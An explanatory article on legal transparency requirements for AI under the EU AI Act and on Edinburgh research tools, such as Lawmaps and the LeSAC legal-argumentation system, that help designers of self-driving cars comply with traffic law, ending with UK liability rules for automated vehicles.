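Gyevnar and colleagues want lawmakers and researchers to define their terms, because similar words describe different things. A simple formula that projects a country's population from past figures is interpretable, since a skilled reader can follow it. It becomes explainable only when a tool shows ordinary people which figures mattered. If a self-driving car displays a message that stopping for a pedestrian was lawful and safe, the message is a justification, because it gives a good reason for stopping but doesn't show how the software reached the decision.

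They also criticised the draft for requiring human overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which is impossible when the system is a black box. The final Act requires overseers to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations.

Another proposal was that researchers could deliberately distort a training set to see how the system's behaviour changed, or publish a datasheet recording how and why the data was collected. The draft's rules on training, validation and testing data suited systems that learn from labelled examples, but were less suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

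The remaining two proposals are about explanation tools. Many of these tools meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so the first proposal is for regulators to clarify their legal status. The second is for regulators to assess each tool and the system it explains as one unit.

### One certificate or two?

There is a strong case for assessing a system and its explanations together, because an explanation can change what people do with an output. Imagine that a hospital system makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases. With one explanation tool, doctors catch six of the mistakes but wrongly overrule two correct answers, which leaves six errors. Another tool makes every answer sound convincing, so doctors catch only one mistake and nine remain. Testing the system alone would not reveal this difference, because the underlying system is the same with either tool.

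Many tools for explaining AI decisions work out an explanation after the decision, and may misrepresent how the system reached it. Different tools can also give very different explanations of the same data. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Testing a tool alone could miss these problems, and they want tests with human participants from the groups that would use or be affected by the system.

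They recognise that a company that improves only the explanation tool may have to certify the whole system again, and so may prefer to keep the old tool. The final Act eases this problem. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, but a change that the company planned for in the original assessment does not count as one. An unplanned change counts only if it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. When a new assessment is necessary, it could concentrate on whether people make better decisions with the new tool.

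The paper also opposes the general use of "model-agnostic" tools, which can explain many different systems, because they do not account for the setting in which each system works. This objection goes too far if it discourages outside checks. An applicant's expert may want to test a bank's system with an independent tool because the bank chose the official one. Regulators could certify a system together with the tool its maker supplies and still allow others to examine the system with their own tools.

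### Who writes the standards?

The Act's requirements are too general for a programmer to build from. The Act leaves much of the detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company doesn't have to follow their standards, but if it does, the law presumes that its system complies with the requirements they cover. If it interprets the Act for itself, it bears the risk of being wrong. Many companies may also certify their own systems without an independent assessor, which makes the standards even more important.

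Gyevnar and colleagues doubt that these bodies have the expertise or the remit to judge effects on human rights. Because industry has so much influence over the bodies, the researchers expect them to favour compliance-oriented transparency, which a company can satisfy with documents. The researchers see advantages in the UK's plan to rely on sector regulators, who often have legal expertise and a statutory duty to consider human rights. But the plan gave the regulators no new powers, so they might have been unable to correct problems they recognised.

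The paper's concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about the standards, not based on a study of how the committees work. Both the draft and the final EU Act also allow the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately protect fundamental rights. This safeguard helps only if someone at the Commission notices the weakness and is willing to act.

In his University of Graz interview, Schafer said that law schools do not normally teach students to read or reason with technical standards, and that legal theorists have hardly studied them. He wants experts from law and the humanities to help write these standards. An Austrian Standards fellowship paid for his research in Graz.

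The two bodies also missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards, which the Commission had requested in 2023. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

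## Helping designers of self-driving cars comply with the law

Schafer has worked with computer scientists on software that would advise the designers of self-driving cars on the law. These engineers decide how a car will behave at a junction, and so whether it will obey the law there, but engineers seldom learn to read statutes. Schafer has also complained that lawyers seldom learn to read technical standards.

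Much of this work came out of the TAS Governance Node, one of seven research groups in a UK programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Subramanian Ramamoorthy of Edinburgh's School of Informatics led the node, which had about £3.2 million in funding according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020). The university's *Research projects within AIAI* lists the node as running from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2024.

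The TAS Governance Node began by observing that regulators still assume a person is in charge of a machine and can step in, as a pilot can with an autopilot. It planned new tools for developers and regulators, and case studies of autonomous systems going through regulatory approval. Schafer and his colleague Lachlan Urquhart led the legal and social research. Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation* describes Schafer's part as studying how such systems could embody legal rules and human values, and which kinds of governance already exist for them. Urquhart worked on a "trustworthy by design" toolkit for developers.

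### Why traffic law is hard to program

Traffic law looks like a good candidate for programming. Henry Prakken found in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* that the Dutch rules are fairly short, stable and precise, because road users have to coordinate quickly. But the rules still contain vague terms. For example, drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close for that to be reasonable.

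The rules also conflict. A driver must not block a junction, but a police officer may order a car to stop in one. Dutch law ranks the officer's instructions above signs and rules, and a programmer can copy that ranking. It is harder to make a car recognise that someone waving at the roadside is a police officer.

Dutch law also has a general ban on endangering or obstructing traffic, which can override the specific rules. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which it will apply. Prakken mentions a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with traffic queuing behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety.

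*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), by McLachlan, Neil, Schafer and three others, identifies another difficulty. Manufacturers have long followed exact technical rules about how to build brakes, while drivers follow loosely worded rules about when to use them. The maker of a self-driving car has to satisfy both, but the technical rules include no explanation of how they contribute to lawful driving. The paper calls this the "semantic normative gap".

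Some rules for drivers make little sense for a machine. The Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey, but a car with rear-facing cameras may not need mirrors. Drivers must also make sure that children wear seat belts. If nobody is driving, lawmakers have to decide whether the car or an adult passenger takes over that duty.

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center had similar trouble when they formalised part of Germany's road traffic act. In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), they call the problem of ensuring that a rule has the same meaning in the machine as in law the "congruence problem".

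### Taking a road rule apart

McLachlan and colleagues rewrite each rule in stages, starting with structured English, which puts conditions, exceptions and consequences on separate lines. They then turn this into Boolean logic, which uses only "and", "or" and "not", and draw the result as a flow chart called a Lawmap. Engineers can use these to design a system and to check it afterwards.

Rule 99 of the Highway Code, on seat belts, is one of their examples. Let A mean that the occupant is an adult, or a child who is over 14 or taller than 1.35 metres. Let C mean that no belt is available. The rule then becomes:

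belt required = A and not C.

Because a car's sensors may give only an uncertain estimate of a passenger's height, the researchers also built a Bayesian network from the seat-belt rules. They checked it by entering the facts for each formula and examining the network's output.

The rule for younger children shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In structured English, it covers a child who is at least three *and* below the age or height limit. The formula in the 2021 version seems to join these conditions with "or", so it would also cover a two-year-old, because she is under 14. If her family had to make an unexpected short trip without a child seat, one formula would require a child seat and another would require an adult belt.

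The researchers also spent three weeks around London testing three cars with driver-assistance systems against 23 road rules. The newest, a 2020 BMW, failed 13 of the 28 checks. It repeatedly read a 30 mph sign as 80 mph, and its lane-change system would cross a double solid white line. These cars needed a human driver and are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's driverless taxis behave. The researchers didn't test whether engineers who use Lawmaps build more law-abiding cars.

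McLachlan and colleagues concluded that no system could strictly obey every current road rule. A self-driving car may sometimes have to break one, as good human drivers do, to share the road with unpredictable people.

### A legal adviser in the design office

Yiwei Lu, Zhe Yu, Yuhui Lin, Schafer, Andrew Ireland and Urquhart introduced a system called LeSAC in *An Argumentation and Ontology Based Legal Support System for AI Vehicle Design* (2022). They gave a fuller account of it in the workshop volume.

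LeSAC is intended for engineers without legal training. The idea of putting legal software in the design office came from a German project on smart electricity grids, whose software warned designers when a plan would breach data protection law. That project treated the law as settled, but LeSAC's developers wanted something closer to a company's own lawyer, who sets out the possible readings of an unclear law and prepares arguments for defending a design in court.

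LeSAC starts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of legal concepts. One part holds the concepts and the rules that connect them, such as what a driver must do after an accident, and the other holds facts about a particular design and situation. Ordinary ontology software can't reason sensibly from contradictory information, so LeSAC turns the facts and rules into arguments that can defeat one another.

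In the main example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, who needs urgent help. The only passenger is drunk. An engineer proposes that the car ask the passenger to get out and help.

The program builds an argument for this design. Whoever causes an accident must move the injured person to safety, and the example treats the passenger as the driver who caused it. He can't move anyone without leaving the car, so he should leave it. The opposing argument relies on a rule against letting a drunk passenger leave the car alone during a trip. The two arguments conflict, and the program reports an inconsistency.

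The program decides between the arguments by comparing the principles behind the last legal rule used in each. The duty to help is based on protecting human life, and the rule about drunk passengers is based on sparing users extra risk. If protecting life ranks higher, the first argument wins and the passenger should get out; if it ranks lower, he should stay. The engineer receives the conclusion along with the facts, rules and ranking that led to it, and can change one design feature to see what else changes.

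The program's answer depends heavily on how the principles are ranked. An engineer who dislikes the answer could reorder the principles until the design passes. But the explanation would show the order she chose, which partly addresses Schafer's objection to programmers settling legal questions without anyone noticing.

The example also has a logical flaw. It translates "drivers must be sober" as "drivers are sober", so a drunk driver is a logical contradiction rather than someone breaking the law. In a follow-up without Schafer, *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) added symbols for what is obligatory and what is permitted. They also thought the program should explain to the designer why it rejected the alternatives and which values justify its choice. For instance, the law puts a driver's safety before a pet dog's,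 but the reason for doing so no longer applies if the driver is a computer.

The evidence for the 2022 system is a worked case, which the researchers encoded to show that the method was feasible. They did not report a trial with engineers or a real vehicle.

### When the word "driver" no longer fits

The 2022 team argued that self-driving cars don't fit the law's basic categories, because they share some properties with drivers and others with ordinary cars. Their example is the rule that a driver must not be drunk. If the car counts as the driver, it always complies. If a passenger who may have to take over counts as the driver, he must stay sober, but that duty is his, not the manufacturer's. On another reading, the car must check that someone sober is on board. An engineer needs to know which reading is right, because only the last one requires the car to monitor its passengers.

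In *A Theory Repair Based Traffic Regulations Generalisation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues, again including Schafer, try to automate this kind of revision. A theory-repair program compares what a set of logical rules implies with what it should imply, then changes the rules or their concepts to remove the difference. For example, it might split "driver" into whoever controls the car and whoever must be ready to take over. The researchers extended an existing repair system to driving rules and supplied the code.

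Automation could help, since changing one concept may affect dozens of rules. But someone still has to tell the program what the repaired rules should imply. Legislators should decide whether a passenger must stay sober, for example, because a logically consistent answer could still be bad policy.

### Taking a British car to America

Cars also have to comply with several legal systems. *A Legal System to Modify Autonomous Vehicle Designs in Transnational Contexts* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system for adjusting an existing design to another country's law, so that designers would not need a new prototype. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave this approach a simpler logic. The colleagues on both papers were Schafer and Zhe Lin.

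Their logic builds on the Lambek calculus, which the mathematician Joachim Lambek devised to analyse sentences. Unlike ordinary logic, it takes account of the order of premises and of how often each occurs. The researchers attach two numbers to a legal requirement. The first identifies the country, with 1 for the UK and 2 for the US. The second gives the requirement's strength:

- 4 for something mandatory or prohibited
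- 3 for something desirable
- 2 for a recommendation
- 1 for a permission

"Drive on the left · 1 · 4" is therefore a mandatory British rule.

The paper's example is a car that complies with UK law and that its maker wants to sell in the US. The table shows the rules, with their strengths in brackets. The last column assumes that the designer keeps every requirement that doesn't conflict with another.

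| Matter | UK rule | US rule | Design for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Left (4) | Right (4) | Drive on the right |
| Emergency vehicles | Give way (4) | Give way (4) | Give way |
| Number plates | Front and rear (4) | Rear (4); front optional in some states (1) | Fit both |
| Front hood | Must absorb energy (4) | None listed | Keep the UK hood |
| Turning at a red light | Prohibited (4) | Allowed (1) | Do not turn |
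| Headlights in poor daytime visibility | Recommended (2) | Mandatory in some states (4) | Switch them on |
| Distance from the car ahead | Two-second gap (3) | Safe distance for the conditions (3) | Observe both |
| Minor damage | May settle through insurers (1) | Must tell the police above a set amount, such as $500 (4) | Tell the police |

Only the rules on the side of the road and on red lights conflict. The program first compares their strength. The British ban on turning at a red light has strength 4 and the American permission has strength 1, so the ban wins. The rules about which side to drive on both have strength 4. The program therefore compares the country numbers, and the American rule wins because 2 is higher than 1. The adapted car drives on the right and waits at red lights. (The paper misprints one of the British arguments so that it starts from driving on the right, but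 its list of rules has the correct version.)

Letting a British ban prevail in America, where it has no force, is lawful because a driver who may turn at a red light doesn't have to. If the designer made the program compare countries first, the American permission would prevail and the car could turn. Yu and colleagues support several such policies. "Minimal adjustment" changes as little of the original design as possible, "maximum consistency" follows the country with the highest priority throughout, and "caution first" keeps every requirement from both countries that doesn't conflict.

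A designer can follow these numbers more easily than an abstract ranking of principles. However, the single label "US" is too broad, because traffic rules differ between states and even between cities. Most American states allow a right turn at a red light after a full stop, but New York City generally forbids it. A real version would need separate rules for each place, and someone to keep them up to date.

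Yu and colleagues proved that the conclusions their system accepts together never contradict one another. This proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the law was entered into the system correctly. Their other evidence is the case above, which they call simple. They did not test the system with designers or on a vehicle.

### Should the car do the legal reasoning?

Prakken distinguishes three main ways of making a car obey the law. Its makers can design it so that it can't break a rule, enable it to reason about the law as it drives, or train it on many examples. He thinks all three require a formal statement of traffic law, because engineers need something to check the car's behaviour against. The Edinburgh tools could therefore be useful even for cars that learn to drive from data.

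He is more doubtful about legal argumentation software, which usually assumes two opposing sides. A car on the road has no opponent and needs a quick, reliable answer. Dutch court decisions on accidents are also too varied to supply one. This objection has less force against LeSAC, because a designer has time to consider opposing arguments and may have to face them in court later. But LeSAC can't decide when it is "reasonable" to stop at a yellow light unless someone has given it a test. Prakken suggests that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, should write standards that specify what behaviour such vague terms require.

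Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, put legal reasoning in the car. (The first author is Galileo Sartor, not the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor.) They encoded Highway Code rules 170 to 183, on junctions, in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. They want humans and machines to follow the same readable rules.

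They tested the system in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions. When a vehicle enters a junction on red, a simulated camera records a "potential violation". Another part of the program then checks whether the vehicle had permission. It finds that an ordinary car deserves a penalty and an ambulance does not.

In the simulation, the sensors are always right, so it leaves out the problem of recognising a police officer. McLachlan and colleagues also doubted that a car could do this kind of reasoning quickly enough in traffic. This reasoning may be most useful afterwards, because a log of it could help investigators find out why the car acted as it did. Sartor and colleagues suggest that software could eventually extract the rules from the Highway Code, with human experts checking the result.

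### Who pays after a crash?

Someone can be liable for an accident even if the car obeyed traffic law. Prakken explains that in the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle must normally compensate an injured pedestrian or cyclist even if the driver broke no rule. The owner can avoid liability by proving *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control, but courts rarely accept this defence. A technical defect doesn't qualify, and a cyclist suddenly crossing the road usually doesn't either.

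Sartor and colleagues contrast negligence, which is a person's failure to take reasonable care, with product liability, which depends on a defect. They argue that when a car does all the driving, its makers should be liable if it performs worse than a careful human would. Compliance with the Highway Code would help a manufacturer defend itself but might not be enough, because a car could stay within the speed limit and still fail to slow down for children playing beside the road.

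The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 made compensation simpler for victims. The insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. LeSAC's explanations could become evidence at that point. They might show that the manufacturer chose a defensible reading of the law, or that it knew about a safer design and rejected it.

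The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and adds a system of authorisation. A car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", but the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't require the perfect obedience that McLachlan and colleagues thought impossible. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and regulators can fine the company.

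The Act also clears up some of the confusion about who counts as the driver. Some cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive, but is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Other cars won't need one. A licensed operator will oversee their journeys, so a drunk passenger would have no driving duties. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that a user-in-charge still make sure children wear seat belts.

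Much of this depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.
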